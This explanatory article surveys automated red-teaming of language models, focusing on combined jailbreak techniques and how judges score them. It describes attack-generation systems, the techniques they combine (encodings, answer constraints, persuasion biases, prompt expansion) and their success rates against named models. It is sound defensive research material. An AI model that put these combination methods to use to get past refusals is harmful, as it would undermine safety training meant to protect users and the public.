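# Automated red-teaming of language models for coupled safety flaws

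## What coupled safety flaws are, and how single-flaw testing works

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. The practice began in the US military, which ran Cold War simulations in the 1960s to anticipate threats from the Soviet Union, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). It later spread to computer security. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, describe red teams there as simulating an adversary's attacks to help defenders prepare. The developers of large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, then borrowed the idea. They train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime, and red-teamers look for wordings, usually called jailbreaks, that get an answer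 anyway.

People wrote the first such prompts by hand. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) released 38,961 attacks, only a tiny sample of what users might type into a chatbot. In automated red-teaming, a program, often another language model, writes the prompts, and a program usually grades the responses as well.

Most automated red-teaming is single-flaw testing. It measures one kind of harm at a time, or one technique, meaning one way of rewording, framing or encoding a request to get past a refusal. Safety flaws are coupled when nobody can predict their joint effect from testing each one alone. Two rewordings that fail separately may succeed together, and fixing one flaw may open another. This matters because real attackers mix techniques. Most of the jailbreak conversations analysed in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) carried several technique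 labels, and Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) also observe in *AI Security Leaderboard* that a jailbreak usually consists of several techniques.

### The testing loop

A test starts with a harmful request that the model should refuse. An attacker, which may be a list of templates, a search algorithm or a language model, turns the request into one or more test prompts. The model under test, called the target, replies to each prompt. A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, then decides whether the reply fulfils the harmful request. In many systems, the attacker uses the verdict to revise the prompt and tries again.

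The share of test prompts that succeed is the attack success rate. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f_T(x_i),\,y)$$

Here *y* is the harmful behaviour, *g* is the attack method that produced the *N* test prompts *x*, and *f* is the target model, whose reply stops after *T* tokens (word fragments). The judge *c* returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. If 30 of 200 prompts succeed, the rate is 15%.

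Every symbol in the formula requires a choice. Mazeika and colleagues count a reply as a success if the model clearly tries to carry out the harmful task, even if the result is wrong, so that an incompetent model is not mistaken for a safe one. They fixed the cut-off *T* at 512 tokens. With the text-matching judges of earlier work, the choice of *T* could change the success rate by up to 30%.

*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies, treats a success rate as a property of a whole configuration: the model, the attack, the defence, the sample of requests and the judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published conclusions rest on comparisons between rates that are not comparable. Work on coupled flaws is especially vulnerable to this problem because showing that two techniques interact requires at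 least three success rates, one for each technique and one for the pair. If the judge or the requests change between those measurements, an interaction can appear where none exists.

### From models testing models to HarmBench

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of the full loop at DeepMind. Their target was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A language model wrote half a million questions to open a conversation, the chatbot replied, and a smaller model trained to recognise offensive language flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model for drawing offensive replies. The share of replies flagged rose above 40%, but the questions became less varied. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of them,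 because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked so well.

The paper also covers other harms, each with its own detector. Among the replies to the same half-million questions, 1,709 repeated passages from the training text. In a separate run of 100,000 questions, 3,206 replies contained phone numbers. The paper gives separate totals for offensive language and repeated training text, though both come from the same replies. These totals can't show whether the two flaws are coupled, meaning whether an offensive reply was also more likely to leak training text.

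By 2024 there were many methods for attacking language models but no standard way to compare them. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers and built HarmBench to replace them. It contains 510 harmful behaviours in seven subject categories, including cybercrime and harassment, and the first results covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) credits HarmBench with a clearly specified threat model and reproducible scoring, where earlier datasets had ad hoc metrics. HarmBench is also the standard example of a single-technique comparison, which measures the success rate of one attack method against one model at a time.

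Every attack did badly against at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. The same researchers also trained a model against one attack, which optimises a prompt using the target's internal gradients. That attack then succeeded 5.9% of the time against this model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the more robust models at the time. The training helped less against different kinds of attack, so resistance to one technique was already a poor guide to resistance to another.

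The results grid has no row for two techniques used together that could be compared with a row for each technique alone. Some of the 18 methods, such as the set of jailbreaks written by people, probably mix techniques inside a single prompt. But each method gets only one score, which can't be divided among its techniques.

### Two causes of failure

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes of jailbreaks, and later papers still build on them. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other so that refusing would mean disobeying an instruction that looks harmless. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model gets its general abilities from a vast and varied body of text and its refusals from a much smaller one. It may therefore be able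 to interpret a request in an unusual form that safety training never covered, and answer it like any other.

To test the idea, the researchers ran 30 attack methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests adapted from the developers' own red-teaming. One technique, which uses competing objectives by restricting how the model may phrase its answer, succeeded on 25% of the requests against GPT-4. When its instructions were reversed, it succeeded on none. This fits the hypothesis, though the researchers had no access to the models' internals and call their confirmation indirect.

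Two flaws with separate causes could plausibly interact. On this account, a model refuses only if it recognizes the request as a kind it should refuse and its safety training outweighs its training to follow instructions. An unusual encoding makes recognition less likely, while a restrictive instruction strengthens the tendency to obey. Either may be too weak alone to prevent a refusal, but the two together may be enough. Two encodings might add little to each other, since both affect recognition. A combination can also fail if the model cannot read the encoding, because it then misses the accompanying instruction as well. Something like this happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The combinations that broke GPT-4 did not work on it, which Wei and colleagues attribute to the smaller model's inability to understand complex inputs.

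Their figures also show how easy it is to see an interaction that may not exist. One of their combinations joins two techniques that constrain the form of the answer with one that encodes the request. The last row below is calculated from the rows above it, assuming that the three techniques act independently and that a request gets through whenever at least one works. For GPT-4, this gives 1 − (0.78 × 0.75 × 0.66), or 61%.

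| Share of 32 requests that succeeded | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint on how the answer opens | 22% | 0% |
| Constraint on the wording of the answer | 25% | 16% |
| Encoding of the request | 34% | 38% |
| All three together | 56% | 66% |
| Expected if the three were independent | 61% | 48% |

On GPT-4, the combination does much better than any of its parts alone, but no better than three techniques acting independently would. On Claude v1.3, it beats that baseline by about six requests out of 32, which is only weak evidence of an interaction.

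Wei and colleagues suggested that combinations of simple attacks may be the hardest to defend against because there are so many of them. The models they tested are out of date, but the reasoning remains relevant. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) apply mismatched generalisation to these combinations. They argue that a model may have learned to handle each technique separately but not together, and that the number of combinations grows too fast for any training set to cover. Their experiment is very small and uses a single open model, so the argument is more persuasive than the result.

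### Three kinds of coupling

Sinha and colleagues point out that individually safe components can interact to form a vulnerable system, a pattern security engineers already know, and that vulnerable components can form a safe system with proper controls. In language models, the coupling can arise in three places, and each calls for a different comparison.

Techniques in one prompt can interact. Suppose a bakery runs a chatbot that must not reveal the spice mix in its gingerbread. A customer asks for the mix in Welsh, and the chatbot refuses. Another asks for it as the answer to a crossword clue, and the chatbot refuses again. A third writes the crossword clue in Welsh, and the chatbot reveals the mix. A prompt that uses two or more techniques is a combination. The interaction is the difference between the combination's measured effect and the effect expected from its parts under a stated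 rule, such as the independence rule in the table. The techniques show synergy if the combination does better than the rule predicts, and interference if it does worse. Both are common enough to matter. In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choio and colleagues (2026) found that most pairs of simple techniques failed to beat their parts, while a small fraction did.

Coupling can also arise between risk dimensions, the separate kinds of failure that testers measure in one model, such as harmful compliance, social bias or leakage of personal data. After the bakery retrains its chatbot to guard the spice mix, the chatbot leaks less but needlessly refuses more questions, such as whether the gingerbread contains nuts. This happens without anyone writing a clever prompt. To see the problem, a tester has to compare the model before and after the repair on dimensions that the repair didn't target.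 *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) reports shifts of this kind in most of its tests.

The last place is between successive failures, where an earlier one makes a later one possible or more likely, forming a chain. A customer tells the chatbot that he works in the kitchen, and the chatbot wrongly believes him. Three messages later he asks for the spice mix and gets it, although the chatbot would have refused a stranger who asked the same question. The proper comparison is to ask the later question twice, once with the earlier failure in the conversation and once without. Perez and colleagues saw an early sign of such an effect when they let two models converse and found that "offensive replies beget offensive replies". Repeated provocation by the questioner could explain part of that pattern, so the comparison without the earlier failure matters.

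### Breadth is not coupling

A test suite can be very large and still not test how flaws interact. Suppose it reports a separate success rate for each of ten harm categories. Adding an eleventh category would add another rate, but none of the rates would show whether a change in one category affects another.

Testing techniques separately can also miss how they interact. For example, two techniques might each succeed on 20% of requests against each of two models. Combined, they might succeed on 36% of requests against one model, as expected if they work independently, but on 80% against the other. A suite that runs the techniques only separately would report identical results for both models. Detecting the difference requires testing the combination too, and comparing it with the separate results using the same requests and the same judge. For ten techniques, this adds 45 pair tests to the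 ten single tests, or 90 if the order of application matters.

Pooling the results of separate attacks does not show how two techniques behave in the same prompt either. Wei and colleagues also scored an "adaptive" attacker, who succeeds on a request if any one of 28 attacks works, and this attacker succeeded on all 32 requests in the set. The result is a useful warning about coverage, but it measures only what a persistent person could do by trying one attack after another.

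Many systems that present themselves as broad or holistic are broad in this sense. *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2024), subtitled a holistic survey, has separate parts for value misalignment, attacks, misuse and autonomous AI. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its framework finds more vulnerabilities and covers more threat categories than competing methods on the same budget. For agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, *SIRAJ* (2025) aims to uncover as many risky outcomes as possible within each category. Finding more flaws is useful, but it doesn't show whether they affect each other. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) makes a broader criticism, that current practice concentrates on individual model vulnerabilities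 and overlooks what emerges when models, users and their surroundings interact.

The study of coupled flaws has no settled name, so relevant work is hard to find. Wei and colleagues refer to combination attacks, Shida and colleagues to compound jailbreaks, and Bugnot and colleagues to compositional jailbreaking. Timm and colleagues call a single technique a primitive and a combination a composite. Meng and colleagues, who study repairs rather than attacks, use the term cross-risk interactions. A study that uses a word like "compositional" may not measure an interaction. Bugnot and colleagues note that earlier systems mostly combined techniques to make attacks work better, and scored the finished prompt without measuring what each part contributed.

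## How prompts that combine techniques are generated

Programs that combine techniques follow the usual testing loop but merge several techniques from a stock into each prompt. Three systems from 2024 drew on a library of techniques or a fixed set of categories. From 2025, researchers increasingly had a language model select the combination, keep a record of what had worked, or train on its own successes.

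Most of these generators keep whichever prompts succeed most often. That suits an attacker, but it makes the results hard to use as evidence about coupled flaws. Suppose a generator's best prompt against the bakery's chatbot asks for the spice mix in Latin, in rhyme, on behalf of an allergy inspector, and works 70% of the time. The chatbot might give the recipe just as often to anyone who claims to be an allergy inspector. In that case the prompt exploits only one flaw, and the Latin and the rhyme do nothing, but the generator can still keep them because they don't lower the success rate. To check this, a tester has to remove the parts one at a time and rerun the prompt on the same requests, which is called an ablation.

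### Attacks written as programs

Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024) introduced a formal notation for combination attacks in *H4RM3L*. In their system, h4rm3l, an attack is a short computer program. Each step takes a piece of text and returns a changed version. One step might encode the text, and another might translate it or wrap it in a role-play. The steps run in a fixed order, and each works on the previous step's output. The program doesn't contain any particular request, so a tester can apply it to a whole set of requests and measure its success rate.

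The search starts from 22 known attacks written in this notation. In each round, a language model receives 15 example programs and writes 20 new ones. The system tries every valid new program on five harmful requests, and GPT-4 judges the replies. Programs that beat the average success rate of the example pool join the pool and can serve as examples in later rounds.

The researchers compared several rules for choosing the 15 examples, including picking them at random. The rule that worked best favours examples with a high success rate, and favours them more strongly as the search goes on. For an example with success rate *s* in round *t*, it draws a number from

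$$P(s,t,\lambda) = \mathrm{Beta}\big(\lambda t s,\ \lambda t(1-s)\big)$$

The Beta distribution covers the numbers between 0 and 1. Here its mean is an example's measured success rate, *s*, and it narrows each round at a rate that depends on the constant *λ*. In early rounds, a mediocre example can draw a high number by luck, so the search explores. In later rounds, the draws stay close to the measured success rates, so the successful examples dominate. Against GPT-4o, the 20 best programs found under this rule averaged more than 80% success by the tenth round.

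The search produced 15,891 new attacks, of which 2,656 had an estimated success rate of at least 40%. Doumbouya and colleagues then ran the best ones on a larger sample of 50 requests. The highest success rate for each model ranged from 44% on Claude 3 Sonnet to 94% on GPT-4o. The best new attack beat the best existing one by 10 percentage points on GPT-3.5, and by 32 to 50 points on the other five models. The Claude figures aren't comparable with the rest, because Anthropic noticed the harmful requests and added filters to the researchers' account.

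The result most relevant to coupled flaws is that attacks with more transformations generally had a higher average success rate. The researchers found this by grouping 10,460 of the synthesised attacks by how many transformations each one contained. As they argue, this supports the suggestion by Wei and colleagues that combining attacks can make them more successful, but it is much weaker evidence that the techniques interact.

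Under the independence rule, three techniques that each succeed on 20% of requests would together succeed on 49%, so success would rise with the number of techniques even if none affected the others. A longer program is also more likely to contain at least one strong step. The search may also link length to success, because the model writes later programs after seeing better examples, and those programs may also tend to be longer.

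Individual scores are also noisy. A program with a true success rate of 40% has about a 9% chance of succeeding on at least four of the five requests in a trial, so with thousands of programs, a fair number will get into the pool by luck. Averages over thousands of attacks are less noisy, but a claim about any one combination needs a fresh test on more requests.

In the paper's ablation of the building blocks, the researchers removed the named techniques and left the model only two generic ones, a template that wraps the request and a slot for arbitrary code. The 20 best programs then averaged less than 70%, even after 80 rounds. So techniques designed by people help the search, but the ablation doesn't show whether they help each other. The researchers also found that minor variants of the same attack had very different success rates. An interaction between techniques could cause that, but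 so could a model's sensitivity to wording.

The notation makes the right comparison easy, since a tester can delete one step of a program and run the rest. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has since built its own library of techniques.

### Mined tactics and a grid of styles

WildTeaming, also from 2024, mines logs of conversations between users and chatbots for tactics that the users tried. A language model then rewrites a harmful request using several of these tactics at once. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists WildTeaming among the systems without automatic refinement, meaning that it does not keep revising a prompt in response to failures.

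Sampling tactics without regard to success is a handicap for an attacker but could be an advantage for someone studying how tactics interact. Strong and weak tactics both appear in many different combinations, so a statistician can compare the combinations that contain a tactic with those that don't, and estimate what it contributes and which other tactics it needs. A generator that optimizes for success loses this evidence because it stops using tactics that failed early on.

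Rainbow Teaming, the third of the 2024 systems, uses a grid instead of a list. One side of the grid lists categories of harm, such as fraud, and the other lists styles of attack, such as role-play. Each cell holds the best prompt found so far for its harm and style. The system takes a prompt from the grid, uses a language model to mutate it to suit a particular cell, and has a judge compare the new reply with the reply to the prompt already there. The cell keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful reply. This fills the grid with varied prompts, whereas an ordinary search might produce many versions of the same one.

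The grid pairs a harm with a style, so it can show an interaction between a technique and a kind of harm, such as role-play working for fraud but not for harassment. It can't show whether two styles strengthen each other, because it has no axis for a second style. A cell may still hold an unlabelled combination, since a prompt that moves from the role-play column to another column may keep some of the role-play.

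Later systems reused parts of this work. AutoRedTeamer, for example, includes mutations from Rainbow Teaming among its techniques. In tests by Zhou and colleagues against Llama 3.1 70B, AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 82% of requests and Rainbow Teaming on 18%. The comparison is a little unfair to Rainbow Teaming, which is meant to fill a grid with varied prompts rather than to make a model comply with one given request.

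### Rewarding variety in training

With a grid, people must decide in advance what to vary. Training an attacker model avoids this, but the attacker tends to repeat itself. In 2022, Perez and colleagues' attacker kept returning to the same question about being invisible. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) addressed this problem by rewarding the attacker for changing its style.

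Their method begins with a language model that writes a long list of goals. Each goal comes with a yes-or-no question for the judge, such as whether a reply explains how to commit a particular crime. Reinforcement learning then trains an attacker to reach the goals. The attacker makes several attempts at each goal, sees its earlier attempts, and receives the reward

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{diversity}} \times R_{\text{length}}$$

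The success term comes from the judge. The example term applies to the first attempt and keeps it close to a sample attack for the goal. The diversity term applies to later attempts, and the length term penalises long prompts. Because the terms are multiplied together, a high diversity score can't make up for a failed attack.

To measure diversity, the researchers turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. They remove the part of the embedding that reflects the goal and treat the remainder as the style. The reward is then

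$$R_{\text{diversity}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(\text{style}(p_t),\ \text{style}(p_T)\big)$$

where *p<sub>T</sub>* is the current attempt and the *p<sub>t</sub>* are the earlier ones. An attempt that closely copies any earlier attempt earns almost nothing. The researchers tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo, and compared it with an attacker that they trained for success alone and with a "curiosity" method from earlier work, which also penalises repetition.

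| Attacker | Success rate | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no training | 1% | 0.67 |
| Trained for success only | 96% | 0.05 |
| Trained with the curiosity reward | 69% | 0.21 |
| Trained with the style reward | 79% | 0.48 |

The style reward produced nearly ten times as much variety but lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points. The 79% success rate counts replies that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged as unsafe. When the researchers instead checked whether the reply met the attacker's assigned goal, their multi-step attackers succeeded only 3% of the time, because they had mostly learned to set off the classifier and ignore the goal.

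This reward measures variety between attempts. An attacker can earn all of it by using a different single technique in each prompt or by combining techniques within prompts, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two. Beutel and colleagues found that an attacker could easily raise its diversity by adding arbitrary text to its prompts, so they penalized long prompts. Like the Latin and the rhyme in the bakery example, this padding didn't make the attack meaningfully different. A length penalty discourages padding but doesn't identify which parts of a prompt are padding.

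### Agents that choose the mix

*CoP* (Xiong, Chen and Ho, 2025), short for composition of principles, uses a language model to decide which techniques to combine. People write a list of principles, each a one-line description of a way to edit a prompt. The paper's version has seven, all general operations such as expanding, shortening, rephrasing or changing the style of a prompt. For each harmful request, an agent running on Grok-2 picks any number of principles and applies them all in a single rewrite. Unlike h4rm3l, CoP has no fixed order of edits and no intermediate text, so a tester can't tell from the finished prompt which words came from which principle.

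A judge model, usually GPT-4, gives each attempt two scores from 1 to 10. The success score measures how fully the target's reply carries out the original harmful request. The similarity score measures how close the rewritten prompt is to that request, because the agent sometimes changes the subject. The system discards any prompt with the minimum similarity score. A prompt with a higher success score than all earlier ones becomes the starting point for the next rewrite. In most of the experiments, the search stops when a reply gets a success score of 10 or after ten attempts.

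CoP reached success rates between 71% and 77% on several open models. On Llama 2 70B it succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 47.2% for the best earlier method. Its lead was much smaller on a late-2023 version of GPT-4, where it scored 88.75% and AutoDAN-Turbo, an earlier method, scored 88.5%. On smaller samples of 50 requests, it succeeded 60% of the time on OpenAI's o1 and 38% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

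In a test on o1, Xiong and colleagues changed the judge that scored prompts during the search from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and the measured success rate rose from 27% to 70%. GPT-4 had been giving low scores to prompts that worked, so the search discarded them. A combination of techniques can therefore seem less effective than it is if the judge underrates its prompts.

Xiong and colleagues also looked at which principles appeared in successful attacks, using 150 requests and six target models. Expansion alone was the most common strategy, accounting for 12% of the successes. Expansion with an inserted phrase accounted for 9.8%, expansion with a change of style for 6.0%, and a mixture of new content, expansion and rephrasing for 5.7%. Shortening did not appear among the effective strategies. The researchers conclude that safety training is more vulnerable to diluting harmful content than to condensing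 it.

These figures are shares of the successes, not success rates. If the agent chose expansion for most of its attempts, expansion would dominate the successes even if it worked no better than anything else. Expansion alone tops the list, and it also appears in each of the leading mixtures, so the other principles in those mixtures may contribute little. To tell, we would need to know how often each principle alone and each mixture succeeded, out of all the times the agent tried it.

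Grok-2 refused to choose principles for 16 of the 400 test requests, so the researchers added a preliminary step to CoP in which the agent turns every request into an initial jailbreak prompt, using any method. An attack labelled as expansion alone may therefore expand a prompt that already contains several techniques.

The query counts suggest that this initial prompt could matter a lot. Successful attacks on Gemini Pro 1.5 needed 1.357 queries on average, so at least 64% of them must have needed only one. In the published algorithm, the first query to the target tests the initial prompt, before the agent has combined any principles. If the researchers counted that query, most of the successes on Gemini came without combining any principles. If they started counting at the first combined prompt, the average doesn't imply this. The success rate of the initial prompt alone would show how many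 successes needed no combination.

AutoRedTeamer, built by Zhou and colleagues, differs from CoP mainly in having a memory. Its library starts with four attacks written by other researchers and jailbreak writers, including an encoding and an expert's jailbreak template. A second agent then searches the research literature for new attacks, writes code for the promising ones and tests them on a small set of requests. It added eight techniques in the experiments. The system's success rate on Llama 3.1 70B was 75% with only the original four attacks and 82% with the full library.

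When the system attacks a request, it looks up similar past requests and the techniques that worked on them. It also tracks each technique's success rate and cost, and how well different sequences of techniques have done. A language model uses this information to pick the next technique. It follows instructions rather than a formula, and these favour techniques that have worked, techniques that complement those already applied, and some that the system has rarely tried.

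One entry requirement could hide coupled flaws. A new technique must succeed on at least 30% of the small test set, and the agent reworks any that falls short. This keeps out broken code, but it also tends to exclude techniques that are useless alone but effective when combined with others, like the Welsh request and the crossword clue in the bakery example.

Zhou and colleagues ablated the selection rule on GPT-4o. The full system succeeded on 69% of requests, compared with 43% without its memory and 12% when it picked techniques at random. Choosing techniques well clearly helps a lot. But the memory holds records of single techniques as well as combinations, and learning which single techniques are strong would also raise the success rate. Removing only the records of combinations would show how much the combinations matter.

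Some of the techniques in the library did far better than 12% on GPT-4o when Zhou and colleagues tested them alone. The expert's template succeeded on 37% of requests, the encoding on 39%, and a method that repeatedly refines a prompt on 53%. Techniques combined at random may interfere with each other, but this result is only a hint of that, because the library also contains weak techniques that a random choice would often include.

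Better evidence comes from a test of specific combinations. The researchers reran the ten best combinations from the system's memory on HarmBench requests, because the success rates in memory came from whichever requests the system had tried. The best combination, the expert's template with the encoding, succeeded on 83% of requests against Llama 3.1 70B. The template alone succeeded on 63%. The paper's tables give different figures for the encoding alone, between 32% and 40%.

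Adding the encoding to the template therefore raised the success rate by about 20 points. If the two techniques acted independently, the pair would succeed on 75% to 78% of requests, depending on which figure for the encoding is right. The measured 83% is 5 to 8 points higher. That is a small excess, and some of it is probably luck, because this pair was the best of ten combinations. Zhou and colleagues call their best combinations synergistic, but their evidence is that combinations generally beat single attacks, which doesn't show that they beat the rate expected from independent techniques. Later studies tested for synergy formally.

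In the same experiment, one fixed pair of techniques applied to every request succeeded on 83% of them, while the full adaptive system, which chose techniques for each request, succeeded on 82%. On this target, the agent's choices seem to have added little beyond finding one good pair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was harder to attack. The full system succeeded on 28% of requests there, and the template alone on 14%.

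### Training a model to combine persuasion techniques

In *Exploiting Synergistic Cognitive Biases to Bypass Safety in LLMs*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained the attacker to choose its own combinations of techniques. Their system, CognitiveAttack, draws on a published list of 154 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in human judgement, such as believing a claim because an authority made it. Language models learn from human writing and show some of the same errors, so a request that exploits a bias may get an answer that a plain request wouldn't.

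To build training data, they had the model DeepSeek-R1 rewrite harmful requests so as to exploit one or more biases, and to write down its reasons for choosing them. This gave about 7,000 examples with a single bias and 5,000 with several. A smaller model with 14 billion parameters learned to imitate the examples. Reinforcement learning then improved it with the reward

$$R = \alpha\, S(y) + (1-\alpha)\, I(x_0, x')$$

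Here *S* measures how harmful the target's reply *y* is. A judge rates the reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescale the rating to run from −1 to 1. *I* measures how well the rewritten prompt *x′* keeps the intent of the original request *x*<sub>0</sub>, also from −1 to 1. The weight *α* is 0.8, so *S* counts four times as much as *I*.

A fully harmful reply to a prompt that keeps the original intent gets a reward of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. A half-harmful reply, rated 3, to such a prompt gets only 0.2. If the prompt loses the original intent, a fully harmful reply still gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the attacker could cheat by changing the intent. It rarely did so in practice, and the intent score on HarmBench averaged 98.2%. Neither term of the reward depends on how many biases a prompt contains.

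On HarmBench, the trained attacker's success rate averaged 60.1% across 30 target models. PAP, an earlier method that also rewrites requests with persuasive rhetoric, averaged 31.6%. The trained attacker's rate on individual models ranged from 12.8% on OpenAI's o4-mini to 93.0% on Mistral 7B. Four of the 30 models were also targets during training, but without them the average falls only to 58.5%.

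CognitiveAttack combined biases and also had reinforcement learning against real targets, so the 28.5-point gap between the two methods doesn't measure the value of combining biases alone. To see how much the reinforcement learning contributed, the researchers ran an ablation that compared three ways of producing the attack prompts, using requests from AdvBench, another standard set.

| How the attacker was made | GPT-4o mini | Llama 2 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen-turbo |
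|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 26.3% | 12.4% | 41.5% | 16.3% |
| Imitation of examples | 30.0% | 36.5% | 55.7% | 35.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 64.9% | 94.3% | 94.9% | 88.7% |

The average success rate across the four models rises from 24% with prompting to 39% with imitation and 86% with reinforcement learning. The psychological theme stays the same, and most of the increase comes from the training. This ablation doesn't vary the number of biases, so it can't show how much combining them helps. Measuring that would require training a second attacker in the same way, but with only one bias allowed per prompt, and comparing the two.

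Yang and colleagues have more direct evidence about combinations from an experiment they ran before training the attacker. They had a model rewrite 50 harmful requests using single biases and pairs of biases, then measured how much better or worse each pair did than its single biases. Some pairs did better and others did worse. The researchers attribute the losses to biases that conflict or repeat each other's effect. For instance, a prompt that appeals to expert authority might become less effective if it also invites the reader to distrust experts.

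This is the closest any of these generators comes to testing interaction, because it compares pairs of biases with each bias alone and reports failures as well as successes. It shows that adding a technique can lower the success rate, which a search for the best prompt would never reveal. It has two weaknesses. First, the sample is small. With 50 requests, each one is worth two percentage points, and if a single bias and a pair both really succeeded 25% of the time, chance alone would typically move the measured difference by about nine points. Some large differences are therefore certain to appear when many pairs are tested at once. Second, a pair that beats its single biases may still succeed less often than it would if the biases acted independently.

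Single biases mostly worked poorly. Against DeepSeek-V3, the best of the 154 succeeded on 44% of the 50 requests, and the worst on 2%. Yang and colleagues conclude that single biases have limited power and that attackers need combinations, but the ablation table gives some reason for caution. The 50 requests are a subset of AdvBench, and on AdvBench the attacker that relied on prompting alone succeeded against DeepSeek-V3 41.5% of the time, no better than the best single bias. The comparison is rough, because the requests differ and the best of 154 results will be partly due to luck. Still, if that attacker was free to mix biases, as the trained one was, then mixing alone added very little against this model.

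Yang and colleagues also counted the biases in their attack prompts. Most prompts contained between two and five, and certain pairs recurred, such as authority bias with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The researchers see these pairs as a sign of synergy. The trained attacker often used authority bias, although it succeeded on only 8% of the 50 requests when used alone, so it may well make the techniques it is combined with more effective.

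The appeal to authority may also come from the attacker's training data. The attacker learned from thousands of prompts written by DeepSeek-R1, and if those prompts often cited authorities, the attacker's would too. Reinforcement learning would remove this tendency only if it lowered the reward. Deleting the appeal to authority from the successful prompts and sending them again would help distinguish between the two explanations.

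### Evolving the generator itself

CoP, AutoRedTeamer and CognitiveAttack all run a workflow that people designed. Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTICRED*, handed that design work to a language model too. GPT-5 reads an archive of earlier red-teaming systems along with their success rates, and writes the code for several new ones. Each new system attacks a small set of requests, and the one with the highest success rate goes on to a full test and joins the archive:

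$$A_{n+1} \in \arg\max_{A \in C_n} \mathrm{ASR}(A, T, J, d)$$

*C<sub>n</sub>* is the group of new systems in generation *n*, *T* is the target, *J* is the judge and *d* is the small set of requests. The systems also keep lists of prompts that failed, so that later generations don't repeat them. A variant of the search that aims for diversity rewards systems for attacks that differ from earlier successes, much as in the work of Beutel and colleagues.

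The evolved systems succeeded on 96% of HarmBench requests against Llama 2 7B, compared with 60% for the strongest hand-designed method in the comparison. They succeeded on 98% against Llama 3 8B, 100% against Qwen3-8B and 100% against GPT-5.1, a far newer model than most of the targets in the earlier studies.

The success rate here measures an entire program, which may write prompts, rank them, revise them and try again. The increase from 60% to 96% might come from better combinations of techniques, extra attempts, or better use of the judge. The evolved systems can check each reply with the judge, see how confident its verdict is, and stop as soon as one attack works. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to fix the number of attempts and the access to the judge, then remove techniques from the winning prompts one at a time.

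## How responses are judged

A judge's mistakes carry over into a jailbreak search that relies on it, as Xiong and colleagues found when they changed judges. A judge may have to decide whether a reply is unsafe, whether it answers the original request, and whether anyone could use what it contains.

*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts replies into five classes: rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful. Suppose someone uses a crossword clue in Welsh to ask the bakery's chatbot for its secret gingerbread spice mix. The five classes would roughly correspond to a refusal, the secret shortbread recipe, a remark that gingerbread needs warm spices, a confident list of the wrong spices, and the real mix. A judge that only looks for refusals would count the last four replies as successes, although only the final one reveals the mix.

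Not every study needs all three tests. HarmBench counts any clear attempt, which makes sense for finding out whether safety training failed. Measuring how much help an attacker would get also requires the third test. Bugnot and colleagues apply the first two, counting a combination as successful only if one classifier labels the reply unsafe and another labels it as satisfying the original intent. Their safety classifier agreed with human labels 94% of the time on a general moderation dataset. This high agreement doesn't cover the intent check or the odd replies that combinations produce.

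### When rewriting changes the request

Small changes in meaning can add up when techniques are applied in sequence. A request for the spice mix might become a riddle, then a story, and end up asking about the history of gingerbread. The chatbot answers that question in full, and a judge that sees only the final prompt and the reply cannot tell that the customer's original request went unanswered.

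Liu and colleagues measured how often judges make this kind of mistake. They ran five attacks on four models, using 200 harmful requests, and had five graduate students assess the replies. A widely used GPT-4 judge overstated the attacks' success rate by 27 percentage points on average. The table shows three of the attacks, with the published rates averaged over the four models.

| Attack | Human assessors | GPT-4 judge | Judge with a reference |
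|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting by a language model | 12.0% | 31.5% | 9.6% |
| Rewriting nested in a template | 17.5% | 66.1% | 15.9% |
| Encryption wrapped in code | 5.8% | 37.6% | 5.0% |

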